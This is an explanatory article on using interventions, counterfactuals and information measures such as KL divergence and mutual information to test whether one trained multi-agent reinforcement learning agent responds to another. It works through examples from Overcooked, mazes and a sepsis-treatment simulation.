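# Explaining how a learned agent responds to other agents by intervening on their actions

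## Learned policies and what it means to intervene on them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in a shared environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. After training, one agent's actions are often correlated with another's. Finding out whether one causes the other requires changing what one agent does, keeping everything else the same, and measuring whether the other agent's behaviour changes.

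A simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* shows why the test is needed. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as an environment in which coordination is hard. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, leave them to cook for 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it. Each serving earns both cooks a reward of 20. At every step, each cook moves in one of four directions, stands still, or "interacts" with whatever it faces.

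Suppose two trained agents have divided the work, so that one loads onions and the other carries dishes. An observer wants to know why the dish carrier sets off. It might be responding to its partner having just added the third onion, or to the pot being full, regardless of who filled it. It might also have learned a fixed sequence of steps that happens to fit its partner's. In one of the layouts, neither agent can serve a soup alone, so the layout requires some division of labour.

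A high team score does not show that an agent responds to its partner's actions either, since an agent can coordinate well while ignoring much of what its partner does. *Who Needs to Know?* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. One player chooses A or B, and the partner chooses C, D or E. Both get 1 for the pairs AC, AE and BD, and 0 for any other pair. A is the best reply to both C and E, so the first player has no reason to change its choice when the partner switches from C to E. Lauffer and colleagues call two partner policies strategically equivalent when the same replies are best against both. An investigator who swaps C for E may therefore find no reaction in an agent that would react strongly to D.

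### The game and the policy

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov game, or stochastic game. At each step the environment is in a state s, which in the kitchen means the cooks' positions, what they hold and what is in the pot. All agents choose their actions at the same time, and these form the joint action a. With two cooks and six actions each, there are 36 joint actions. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The game is called "Markov" because the next state depends on the past only through the current state and joint action. Each agent i also receives its own reward, which depends on s and a. Both cooks receive the same reward in the kitchen, but agents' rewards can conflict in other games. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

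Agents often see only part of the state. In the partially observable version of the game, which *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) sets out in full, each agent receives a private observation whose probabilities depend on the state and the previous joint action. The environment determines what the observation contains, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this may or may not include the other agent's actions. An investigator should first check whether the other agent's move appears in the observation or leaves a visible trace. If it does neither, the responding agent (the one whose behaviour needs explaining) has nothing to respond to. Because the agents move simultaneously, the earliest possible reaction comes one step after the move.

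A policy is the rule that turns what an agent has observed into probabilities over its actions. We write it as π(a | h), where a here is the agent's own action and h is its history of observations and past actions. If π(interact | h) = 0.7, an agent with history h interacts seven times in ten. Most policies today are neural networks, though a lookup table is enough for small games.

A recurrent network keeps a running summary of the history, its recurrent state m, rather than rereading all of it at each step. It updates m with each new observation o by a learned function, m′ = f(m, o), and the action probabilities then depend on m′. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents in a kitchen environment and found that the agents' recurrent state came to carry information about how fast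 a partner worked. The recurrent state is in effect a second, hidden input, so editing only the current observation leaves all the earlier evidence about the partner in place.

An agent can also store information about the past outside its network. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) tested two agents in a T-shaped maze where a floor tile at the start indicated which end held the reward. One agent had a recurrent state and the other had none, yet both reached the correct end in at least 97% of ordinary runs. The researchers then pushed each agent to the opposite wall halfway along the corridor. The agent with a recurrent state still reached the correct end with probability 0.996. For the agent without one, the probability fell to 0.107 after one cue and 0.004 after the other, because it had stored the cue in its position by keeping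 to one wall.

### Conditioning and intervening

Causal diagrams let us say exactly what an intervention does. Each diagram represents a structural causal model, in which a function sets each variable's value from its direct causes and some random background factors. An arrow runs from X to Y if X is an input to Y's function. For two cooks, arrows run from the state to each cook's observation, from each observation to that cook's recurrent state, from each recurrent state to that cook's action, and from both actions to the next state. *Causal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Grimbly, Shock and Pretorius, 2021) draws a two-agent system in much the same way.

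No arrow joins the two agents' actions within a step, but the actions can still be correlated because both depend on the same state. For example, a full pot may lead one cook to fetch a dish and the other to move away from the onions. The pot is then a confounder, something that affects both agents' actions and so makes them correlated even though neither causes the other.

The conditional probability P(Y | X = x) describes Y in the cases where X happened to be x. The interventional probability P(Y | do(X = x)) describes Y when someone sets X to x in every case, regardless of what normally determines X. In the diagram, do(X = x) deletes the arrows into X and keeps the others.

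Observed recovery rates can rank two treatments differently from the rates that would result from intervening. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives an example in which patients' ages are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to patients aged 0.8 or more and treatment 1 to everyone else. Under treatment 0, patients recover if they are younger than 0.4; under treatment 1 the limit is lower, say 0.3. In the clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, because they are all too old, while 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of those on treatment 1 do. But if everyone got treatment 0, 40% would recover, compared with 30% if everyone got treatment 1. Treatment 1 looks better in the records because age is a confounder, affecting both which treatment patients get and whether they recover.

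Trained agents show the same gap. In another maze from Déletang and colleagues, a reward pill was on the left whenever the floor was sand and on the right whenever it was grass. Two agents both went left with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left. When the researchers moved the pill independently of the floor, this probability stayed at 0.996 for one agent but fell to 0.536, close to chance, for the other, which had learned to follow the floor.

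Their two-agent example is the closest to the kitchen. A blue and a red agent step left or right at the same time. One chooses at random and the other copies it, with occasional errors. The records fit "blue leads" and "red leads" equally well, so the probability that blue leads stays at 0.5 no matter how many rounds the analyst watches. If the analyst forces red to step left and blue steps right, the probability that blue leads rises to 0.823. If blue steps left, it falls to 0.361. The second shift is smaller because a leading blue would go left half the time anyway.

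### Average effects and single occasions

An interventional probability is an average over situations, whereas a counterfactual is what would have happened in one recorded situation if one thing had been different and the rest the same. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) illustrate the difference with sailors and scurvy in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*. The intervention do(fruit) describes a population in which every sailor has to eat fruit. The counterfactual is whether the sailors who ate meat and fell ill would have stayed healthy if they had eaten fruit instead.

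A partner's action can affect an agent's behaviour in every situation and still have an average effect of zero. This happens if, for example, the partner dropping an onion raises the chance that the agent turns to the dishes by 0.4 in half of all situations and lowers it by 0.4 in the other half.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard three-step method for computing a counterfactual: infer the background factors, including random draws, from what happened; set the variable to its new value; and recompute the outcome. The first step is awkward when the policy is random. Suppose the partner dropped an onion, the policy gave "turn to the dishes" a probability of 0.6, and the agent turned. If the partner had waited, the probability would have been 0.4, but these two probabilities don't determine whether the agent would still have turned on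 that occasion.

Suppose an agent turns with probability 0.6 when its partner drops an onion and 0.4 when the partner waits. If the partner dropped an onion and the agent turned, the probability that it would also have turned had the partner waited depends on how the program draws its actions. One program might draw a number between 0 and 1, keep it for the altered situation, and turn whenever it is below the required probability. The number must then have been below 0.6, and in two cases out of three it was also below 0.4, so the answer is 0.67. A second program might make a fresh draw for the altered situation, which gives 0.4. A third could keep the same number but turn on numbers below 0.6 when the partner drops an onion and on numbers above 0.6 when it waits, which gives 0. Hammond and colleagues point out that there are typically infinitely many such mechanisms behind a single random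 policy, and they adopt independent draws as their default. The change in probability from 0.6 to 0.4 is the same under every mechanism, which is a good reason to compare action probabilities rather than single actions.

### What a trained policy makes possible

An investigator who has the file containing a trained policy, along with its environment, can run the agent repeatedly from the same starting point. The simulator that Déletang and colleagues describe takes the random seed as an explicit input, so the agent and environment together form a deterministic program. The investigator can rewind a run to any step, change an action, a state or the seed, and run a new branch alongside the original. The investigator can therefore compute many counterfactuals that a medical study would have to estimate under assumptions, since a doctor cannot treat one patient twice from the same starting point.

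It also helps to freeze the policy by switching learning off, so that every test uses the same policy. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024) explains that when every other agent's policy is fixed as well, the game reduces to a one-agent problem in which the others are part of the environment. The investigator can then give the responding agent the same recorded input six times, changing only the partner's action, and record the action probabilities each time. This measures the direct response. Measuring the total effect, which includes what happens in the kitchen afterwards, requires continuing the game.

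Freezing a policy also determines which kind of intervention a test can study. Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions made after the agents have settled on their policies from interventions the agents learn of beforehand. In their example, a firm hires workers partly on whether they went to university. If a worker is secretly forced to attend, the firm keeps using its old hiring rule. But if the firm is told in advance that a lottery will decide who attends, it changes its rule and offers everyone a job, because a degree no longer indicates anything about the worker. Tests on a frozen policy are of the first kind, since the policy can't change in response to the intervention. Finding out what the agents would have learned with a different partner requires retraining them.

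A policy network will return probabilities for any input, including many that never occur in play, such as a kitchen in which the partner stands in two places at once. We may learn little from those probabilities about how the network normally behaves.

Few researchers have used these possibilities on groups of agents. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) argue for analysing trained networks directly and describe interpretability work in the multi-agent field as still "anecdotal".

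Often the investigator has only recorded play, for instance because a company will not release its agent. A log typically holds observations and actions, but not the recurrent state or the probabilities of the actions the agent did not take. It also has no replies to moves the other agent never made, and every confounder remains. Working only from observation, Déletang and colleagues watched an unknown agent collect a red pill behind one open gate and asked whether it would have collected the red one had the other gate been open. They trained two stand-in agents, one rewarded for red pills and one for green, assumed that the unknown agent was equally likely to be of either type, and calculated a probability of 0.992. That precision depends on the assumption that the agent was one of these two types. If it had a third kind of policy, such as going to whichever pill is nearer, the figure would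 be invalid.

### Measuring change in bits

Three quantities from information theory recur in this work. With logarithms to base 2 they come out in bits.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution p is: H(p) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), where the sum runs over the actions. A policy that gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 has an entropy of 1.5 bits. A policy that always takes the same action has an entropy of 0 bits.

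The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution p departs from another distribution q: D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log₂ [p(a)/q(a)]. If an onion drop changes a two-action policy from q = (0.5, 0.5) to p = (0.8, 0.2), the divergence is 0.8 × 0.678 − 0.2 × 1.322 = 0.278 bits. Swapping the two distributions changes the result, with D(q‖p) equal to 0.322 bits. If q gives probability zero to an action that p sometimes takes, D(p‖q) is infinite.

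Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), where the last term is the average entropy of Y once X is known. If one agent goes left or right with equal probability and the other goes the same way 80% of the time, the mutual information is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. This equals the KL divergence above because mutual information is the average KL divergence of Y's distribution given X from Y's overall distribution.

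Unlike KL divergence, mutual information is symmetric, so it has the same value whether the blue agent leads or the red one does. When computed from recorded play, it measures association. Two cooks who never react to each other can have one bit of mutual information between their actions if both respond to the state of the pot. If the investigator sets X by tossing a coin, the same formula measures an effect of X, because nothing else then influences X.

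## Choosing which effect to measure

The question "Does agent B respond to agent A?" can have several correct answers for the same pair of agents. The dish carrier in the kitchen might ignore its partner's last move, yet adjust to the partner's general speed and serve far less soup when the partner stops loading onions. An investigator who measures one of these effects and reports another will mislead readers even if the measurements are accurate.

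Before running any test, it helps to write out the full claim about how agent B responds to agent A. A complete claim has the form "changing X from a reference value to a new value changes Y", either in one particular situation or on average over a stated set of situations. For the dish carrier, it might be, "Changing A's last move from 'wait' to 'drop an onion' in B's input makes B more likely to turn to the dishes, on average over the steps at which A dropped an onion." The investigator has to choose what to change, what to measure, what to compare with and which situations to cover. The claim should also state whether B's policy stays frozen, because the answer can reverse if B knows about the change or keeps learning.

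### What to change and what to measure

A's move affects B by changing the kitchen, then B's observation, then B's recurrent state, and an investigator can intervene at any point in this chain. Forcing A to drop an onion changes the kitchen and everything that follows. Editing B's observation so that A appears to have dropped an onion leaves the real pot unchanged. Editing B's recurrent state, which may hold an estimate of how fast A works, bypasses observation. Replacing A's whole policy changes all of A's moves, including its responses to B.

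These tests can disagree. Suppose forcing A to drop one onion does not change B's behavior, but changing B's internal estimate from "slow partner" to "fast partner" does. One explanation is that B uses information about A's speed, but one dropped onion is too little evidence to shift its estimate.

The outcome can be B's action probabilities at the next step, its behaviour some steps later, or the team's reward. Reward is easy to record but gives little information about who reacted to whom. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) discusses an AI system that suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician who can override it. Suppose the patient would have survived if the AI had suggested treatment E instead of C. Survival alone doesn't show whether E is the better treatment or whether suggesting it would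 have prompted the clinician to step in with something else.

An agent can also react without affecting the reward. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, had a language model direct two trained agents that delivered objects on a grid. When the researchers forced one agent to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, the language model gave a new delivery instruction, while the other agent carried on as before. The language model and the other agent both scored zero for their part in the change in reward, the agent because it did not react and the language model because it could not move anything on the grid itself.

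### A door that B cannot see

The *direct response* is the change in B's action probabilities when only its input about A changes. Split B's input into a, which is A's move as B sees it, and c, which is everything else, including B's recurrent state. If a* is the reference move, the direct response in bits is

D( π_B(· | a, c) ‖ π_B(· | a*, c) ).

*Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a measure of this kind for agents with many neighbours. Each agent's policy takes its neighbours' average action as an input. The method replaces that average with one neighbour's action and computes the KL divergence between the resulting policy and the original one.

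The *total effect* includes everything that follows from A's move. For any later quantity Y, such as one of B's actions or the team's reward, it is

E[Y | do(A's move = a)] − E[Y | do(A's move = a*)],

where E means the average over the game's random events. The game continues after the forced move, with both policies frozen.

A small grid shows how much the two effects can differ. B starts in cell 1 of a corridor and must reach cell 7. A door separates cells 4 and 5, and B can see only its own cell and whatever is right next to it. A second passage leads from cell 1 to cell 7 in 8 moves. The team earns 20 minus the number of moves B makes. A is in another room and, on the first step, either flips a switch that shuts the door or waits.

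If A waits, B walks straight through in 6 moves and the team earns 14. If A shuts the door, B walks 3 cells, finds the door shut, walks 3 cells back and takes the second passage. That makes 14 moves, and the team earns 6.

The direct response is zero because B's input contains nothing about A's move. B steps right at its second move with probability 1 whether or not A shuts the door. But shutting the door has a total effect of 6 − 14 = −8 on the team's reward. Its total effect on the probability that B steps right at its fourth move is −1, a drop from 1 to 0.

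B responds to A only through the door, which A controls. Two further tests would confirm this. If the investigator disconnected the switch and A flipped it, B would walk through. If the investigator shut the door while A waited, B would turn back as before. Responses that pass through the environment can look like deliberate reactions to another agent, as when pricing algorithms seem to punish a rival they cannot observe.

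Triantafyllou and colleagues describe a clinician who behaves in the same way. The clinician ignores the AI's suggestions and takes over whenever the patient's condition is critical. The AI's treatments still affect when the clinician takes over, because they affect the patient's condition.

To measure a direct response, we also have to decide what values to hold the rest of B's input at. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when receiving the drug. If we hold aspirin at the level the patient would take without the drug, which is none, we measure the natural direct effect, and it is zero. If we give the patient aspirin both with and without the drug, we measure the controlled direct effect, and the drug works.

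The same thing can happen in the kitchen. Suppose the pot holds two onions, and B fetches a dish only if it sees both A dropping an onion and a full pot. If the investigator shows B the drop but leaves two onions in the pot, as if A had waited, B does nothing. If the investigator shows B a full pot whether A drops an onion or waits, B fetches a dish after the drop but not after the wait. A report of "no direct response" should therefore state what was in the pot.

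### What to compare with

An effect is a difference, so every measurement needs a reference action. Triantafyllou and colleagues mostly compare an alternative action with the one the agent took, but they note that any valid action can be the reference.

A fixed reference, such as "wait", is easy to explain and suits a claim about two particular moves. But B may also react to waiting, for example by going to load the onions itself. The measured difference then reflects B's reactions to both the wait and the drop.

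Drawing the reference at random from all six actions avoids favouring any one of them, but it can select moves that A would never make in that situation.

The reference can also be A's usual mix of actions in the same situation. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) average B's policy over the actions A might have taken, weighting each by its probability. They then compute the KL divergence of B's policy, given A's real action, from this average. This measures how much A's action changed B's behaviour, beyond what the situation already made likely.

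This measure is least informative when A is predictable. If A almost always drops an onion in a given situation, its usual mix of actions is nearly the same as its real action, so the measured effect is close to zero, even though B might react strongly if A waited. The reference can change the size of an effect considerably, so a result is hard to interpret unless the investigator states which reference was used.

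### One moment or an average

A claim about a single occasion requires a counterfactual, which Hammond and colleagues' three-step method can compute. For a recorded episode τ, the total effect becomes E[Y_a | τ] − Y(τ), which is the expected outcome had A's move been a, given the record, minus the outcome that occurred. In one simulated sepsis case where treatment failed, Triantafyllou and colleagues estimated that it would have succeeded with probability 0.82 if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given a different treatment. This estimate is specific to that patient's record and may not hold for other patients.

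An average can hide a strong response that occurs rarely. If B's direct response is 0.5 bits at 2% of steps and zero at the rest, the average is only 0.01 bits. This low average doesn't show that B ignores A, and the steps where B responds may be the ones where coordination matters most. KL divergences are never negative, so they cannot cancel out across situations as differences in probability can.

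The choice of situations matters just as much. In the sepsis simulation for *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou and colleagues used only episodes in which treatment failed. From these they kept 9,197 alternative actions that would each have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8. This sample suits the study of responsibility for failures, but an average over it does not describe how the clinician and the AI usually affect each other.

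### Whether B knows about the change

So far B's policy has stayed the same. Hammond and colleagues introduced causal games, which also cover agents that choose new policies in response to an intervention. A causal game is a causal diagram with variables for chance events and for agents' decisions and payoffs. A decision has no probabilities attached until the agent chooses a policy. Hammond and colleagues add a variable for the policy behind each decision and draw arrows between policies wherever one agent's best choice depends on another's.

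An intervention after policy choice, like secretly sending the worker to university, sets the decision itself, so we solve the original game and then change the move. An intervention before policy choice, like the announced lottery, sets the policy variable, so we change the game and then solve it. This distinction does not depend on the order of moves within the game. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the framework to interventions that only some agents know about.

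One of their examples, taken from earlier work on commitment, shows that the two kinds of intervention can have opposite effects. A chooses up or down, and B chooses left or right without seeing A's move. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B: left | B: right |
|---|---|---|
| **A: up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **A: down** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Up is better for A whatever B does, and B's best reply to up is left. Up and left, with payoffs of 2 and 1, is therefore the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone.

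Now suppose someone forces A to play down. The effect depends on whether B knows this before choosing its policy. If B doesn't know, it still plays left, and each player's payoff falls by 1, to 1 for A and 0 for B. (The paper's text gives A a payoff of 2 here, but its payoff table gives 1.) If B knows, it plays right instead, and each player's payoff rises by 1, to 3 for A and 2 for B.

The game also shows that changing A's policy can affect B even when changing one of A's moves does not. Suppose A commits publicly to choosing between up and down by tossing a fair coin. B then expects 1 from right and 0.5 from left, so it plays right every time. The two players' recorded moves have no mutual information, and forcing the result of a single toss has no effect on B. If A instead commits publicly to always playing up, B switches to left.

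In a causal game, a player who learns of a change is assumed to work out a new best reply. A frozen network applies the rule it has already learned, so announcing A's new policy makes a difference only if the announcement reaches the network's input and the network learned to use it during training. A recurrent agent may also detect a lasting change from A's behaviour and adjust, much as Mon-Williams and colleagues' agents tracked their partners' speed. This is still the response of a frozen policy, because the rule that maps history to action stays the same.

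Retraining B can give yet another result. In the corridor, suppose A shuts the door in every training episode. B would learn to take the second passage from the start and arrive in 8 moves, so the team would earn 12. Shutting the door therefore reduces what the team earns by 2 if B is retrained and by 8 if B's policy is frozen.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, intervene during training. They use an extra module to give one agent an additional goal and let the other agents adapt as they learn, aiming to steer the whole group towards a preferred equilibrium. They tested the method in settings including the cooperative card game Hanabi. Their results concern what a group learns when one member receives guidance, which may differ from how the trained policies would react to something unexpected.

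Retraining is expensive, and Shi, Shishika and Wang (2026), in *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity*, estimate its result instead. Let κ be a number describing the other agent's behaviour, such as its aggressiveness, and let θ*(κ) be the network weights that are locally best for B against it. For a small change Δκ,

θ*(κ + Δκ) ≈ θ*(κ) + S Δκ, with S = −H⁻¹M.

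Here H is the curvature of B's expected reward with respect to B's weights, and M describes how the slope of that reward changes with κ. In a pursuit game, B earned more with the predicted weights than with the old ones before any further training. The estimate holds only near the original policy, so it could miss a jump to a different strategy, such as taking the second passage.

Intervening before the agents choose their policies may also have more than one possible effect, because a game can have several equilibria. So can intervening without the agents' knowledge, if the investigator doesn't know which equilibrium they were playing. In Hammond and colleagues' hiring example, a worker secretly forced to attend university has an expected payoff of −1.5 under some equilibria and 3.5 under others. An investigator who has the trained policy knows which policy is in use, but retraining brings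 the uncertainty back. Separate training runs can settle on different conventions, so the investigator needs several runs to see the range of results.

The table below matches common questions to tests.

| Question | What to change | What to measure | B's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does B react to A's last move? | A's move in B's input, with the rest held fixed | B's next action probabilities | Frozen |
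| Does B use its estimate of A? | The estimate in B's recurrent state | B's next action probabilities | Frozen |
| Does A's move affect B by any route? | A's action in the running game | B's later actions | Frozen |
| Does A's move matter to the team? | A's action in the running game | Team reward | Frozen |
| Did A's move matter on this occasion? | A's action in a replay of the recorded episode | Difference from the recorded outcome | Frozen |
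| Does B cope with a different partner? | A's whole policy | B's behaviour and team reward | Frozen |
| What would B have learned with a different partner? | A's whole policy, before training | B's new policy, over several runs | Retrained |

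## What recorded play can and cannot show

Every test in the table above requires the investigator to change something. Someone who has only a log of play, or who needs to decide which tests to run first, can instead measure how closely the agents' behaviour is associated, using anything from simple counts to heat maps of a network's input. Counts and correlations can be the same whether an agent responds to its partner or to something they both see, so distinguishing the two depends largely on what else is in the log.

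### A light, a leader and two followers

In each round of a simple game, a light shows left or right with equal chance. The leader steps in the direction shown 90% of the time and in the other direction otherwise. The follower moves one step later. Follower 1 always copies the light and ignores the leader. Follower 2 can't see the light and copies the leader with 90% accuracy.

The simplest correlational tool is a table of how often each of the follower's actions comes after each of the leader's. Over 1,000 rounds, either follower would produce these counts on average:

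| | Follower goes left | Follower goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader goes left** | 450 | 50 |
| **Leader goes right** | 50 | 450 |

The 100 mismatches are rounds in which the leader disobeyed the light, in the case of follower 1, or in which the follower miscopied the leader, in the case of follower 2. Either way, the follower goes right 90% of the time after the leader goes right, and 10% of the time after the leader goes left. The mutual information between their actions is also 0.531 bits in both cases, since knowing the leader's action reduces the entropy of the follower's action from 1 bit to 0.469 bits.

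Forcing the leader to go right distinguishes the two followers. Follower 1 still copies the light and goes right 50% of the time, while follower 2 goes right 90% of the time. If we force the leader to go left, follower 1 still goes right 50% of the time, but follower 2 does so only 10% of the time. The leader's move changes the probability of going right by 0 for follower 1 and by 0.8 for follower 2. Recording more rounds without forcing the leader's move would only give a more precise estimate of the same table.

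### Scores computed from the log

Jaques and colleagues call the mutual information between one agent's action and another agent's next action *instantaneous coordination*. They pool all the time steps and report the highest value for any pair of agents. A second version replaces the first agent's action with a message it sends.

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) applied the measure to teams of pursuers chasing an evader. For teams trained with Grupen's own method, it reached 0.375 bits per step, and it rose as the pursuers became slower relative to the evader. Grupen interprets this as information that pursuers exchange through their positions. But the pursuers all watch the same evader, which could correlate their actions even if they ignored each other. The rise could mean that they respond more to each other, or that a harder chase makes all their actions depend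 more on the evader's movements.

Another approach is to train a classifier to predict an agent's actions from the messages it receives. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats higher accuracy as a sign that messages influence the agent more. A classifier given the leader's moves would predict either follower's moves with 90% accuracy.

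Pooling can also hide a real response. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes a game whose payoffs change every round. One player truthfully announces its move and the other chooses the best reply. Suppose the best reply is to match the first player's move in half of the rounds and to do the opposite in the other half. In every round, the announcement determines the second player's choice, but over all rounds that player goes left and right equally often after either announcement. Instantaneous coordination is therefore 0 bits over all rounds, but 1 bit when computed separately for the two kinds of round.

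Convergent cross mapping, a method from ecology, looks for dependence across whole trajectories. If A's movements affect B's, B's track should contain traces of them, so an analyst should be able to estimate A's position from B's track. The method finds earlier moments when B's track followed a similar pattern and uses A's positions at those moments to estimate where A is now. If the estimates improve as the analyst uses more of the recording, that counts as evidence that A drives B.

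*Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Barton, Waytowich and colleagues, 2018) applies this method to three predators chasing a faster prey. It compares three kinds of predator. Chasers headed straight for the prey, spring predators did the same while simulated springs tied them to each other, and the third kind learned with MADDPG, an algorithm that uses every agent's state and actions during training. The MADDPG predators earned the most, with a mean reward of 13.70 on the paper's log scale, against 4.29 for spring predators and 1.85 for chasers.

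All the predators follow the prey, so their tracks would be related even if they ignored each other. To break this link, Barton and colleagues made one predator move like a double pendulum during testing, regardless of where the prey was. This predator strongly influenced the other predators' tracks in the spring group, but had very little influence in the learned group and none among the chasers. This suggests that high reward had not required much response to teammates, although a learned predator might ignore such odd movements and still respond to a normal partner.

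The result also depends heavily on the pendulum, which was an intervention. Without it, the shared prey could have produced a high score in all three groups. Jaques and colleagues add that the method's estimates become less reliable when behaviour is partly random, as it is for many learned policies. A follow-up paper, *Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces* (2018), proposes rewarding agents for a high score during training. Unless someone also breaks the link through the prey during training, agents could probably raise their score by all tracking the prey more closely.

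### When the log is enough

Suppose the log also records the light. The light shows left in about 500 of the 1,000 rounds, and the leader goes right in 50 of these. Follower 1 never goes right in those 50 rounds, while follower 2 does in 45. The same difference appears when the light shows right and the leader goes left.

We can measure this in bits by computing the mutual information between the leader's and follower's moves for each setting of the light, then averaging. For follower 1 the result is 0, because the light determines its move. Follower 2 matches the light with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so its move has an entropy of 0.680 bits given the light. Knowing the leader's move as well reduces this to 0.469 bits, so the two moves share 0.211 bits of information given the light.

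The log now also gives the result of an intervention that nobody carried out. The formula, known as back-door adjustment, is

P(follower right | do(leader right)) = Σ P(light) × P(follower right | leader right, light),

where the sum runs over the light's two settings. For follower 1 it gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 50%, and for follower 2 it gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 90%. These are the figures we got by forcing the leader. The original table gave 90% for follower 1 because the light shows right in 90% of the rounds in which the leader goes right. The adjustment weights each setting by how often it occurs overall.

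This works under two conditions. The log has to contain whatever affects both agents, and the leader has to take each action at least sometimes under each setting of the light. A leader policy that draws its actions at random can meet the second condition on its own. Given the same input, its choice depends only on the random draw, so each draw works like a small experiment. Logging everything the leader's policy takes as input is then enough, provided the follower's behaviour doesn't depend on the same draws.

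That input includes memory. Suppose the light flashes once at the start, both agents remember it, and the log begins just after it goes out. The analyst then has only the original table and can't tell the followers apart. For this reason, Jaques and colleagues hold the responding agent's recurrent state fixed, along with its observation, when they compute causal influence.

The method also fails if the leader never disobeys the light. A follower that copies the light with 90% accuracy would then leave the same logs as one that copies the leader with 90% accuracy. With the light held fixed, the leader's action doesn't vary, so both followers share 0 bits with it. If the leader disobeys in 1% of rounds, follower 2 shares 0.025 bits with the leader instead of 0.211, though it would copy a forced move just as reliably.

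Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, sets out similar conditions for a related problem, learning from recorded play how the environment (as opposed to another agent's policy) reacts to an action. Hidden intentions may affect several agents' actions at once. For agent i's action a_i, the others' joint action b and the recorded history h, the next state s′ has probability

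P(s′ | do(a_i), h) = Σ P(s′ | a_i, b, h) P(b | h),

where the sum runs over b. The formula assumes that intentions affect the next state only through the agents' actions. It is useless on recordings of experts who always act the same way in the same situation, so Ghosh replaced a share of the experts' actions with random ones. As this share rose, a causal discovery algorithm recovered the environment's causal structure more accurately in all three coordination tasks tested. Adding random actions is itself an intervention, though, and can disrupt the cooperation under study. Ghosh saw this most clearly in a task where two agents have to pass each other in a narrow corridor.

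Ghosh's own results contain a misleading correlation. Models with more accurate causal graphs also made better predictions in unfamiliar conditions, with a rank correlation of 0.62. The correlation fell to about zero among models trained with the same share of random actions, because more random actions had improved both the graphs and the predictions.

Holding extra variables fixed can hide a real effect. In the corridor with the door, B responds to A only through the door, so comparing only cases with the door in the same position would remove the effect. Selecting cases by something that both agents affect can also create a false one. If two agents each toss a fair coin and earn a reward when they match, their actions share 0 bits of information over all rounds but 1 bit over the rewarded rounds, so an analyst who studies only successful episodes would wrongly conclude that the agents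 coordinate perfectly.

### Messages that listeners ignored

In 2019, Lowe and colleagues ran an early test that checked correlational evidence against intervention. They trained pairs of small networks to play one-round games in which both players choose an action and each gets a reward from its own payoff table. Both players saw both tables, which changed every round, and could exchange messages before acting without losing any reward. The games had 2, 4 or 8 actions per player, with 4, 6 or 10 possible messages.

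Lowe and colleagues distinguish *positive signalling*, where an agent's messages are related to what it sees or does, from *positive listening*, where messages change the behaviour of the agent receiving them. They measured signalling with *speaker consistency*, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. It averaged 0.20, 0.51 and 0.54 nats for the three game sizes (one nat is about 1.44 bits), while random messages scored below 0.02. Plots of the learned policies also showed one agent clearly signalling its next move.

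The researchers then took 1,000 test games, replaced the message with each possible alternative and recomputed the listener's action probabilities. The resulting influence score was within 2% of the value it takes when messages have no effect in 89.3% of the smallest games, 97.9% of the middle-sized ones and 99.9% of the largest. That no-effect value is 1.386 in the smallest games, the natural logarithm of the number of messages, rather than the zero one might expect. The listeners therefore did react to messages in some of the smallest games, but rarely.

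In a second experiment, the researchers replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, throughout training. The agents could not have learned anything from the messages they received, yet speaker consistency was 0.20, 0.49 and 0.60, about the same as before. This happened because one set of layers produced both the action and the message. These layers learned to separate situations by which action was best, so the messages varied with the action as a side effect. With separate networks for actions and messages, speaker consistency fell to 0.03, 0.12 and 0.02.

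The listeners also had little reason to attend to the messages. A classifier trained to predict the opponent's move from the payoff tables did about as well without the message as with it. Lowe and colleagues don't claim that this exact failure is common, though they expect it could occur wherever actions and messages share layers. The failure also appeared when they used a different training algorithm and gave the agents a memory of the last five rounds.

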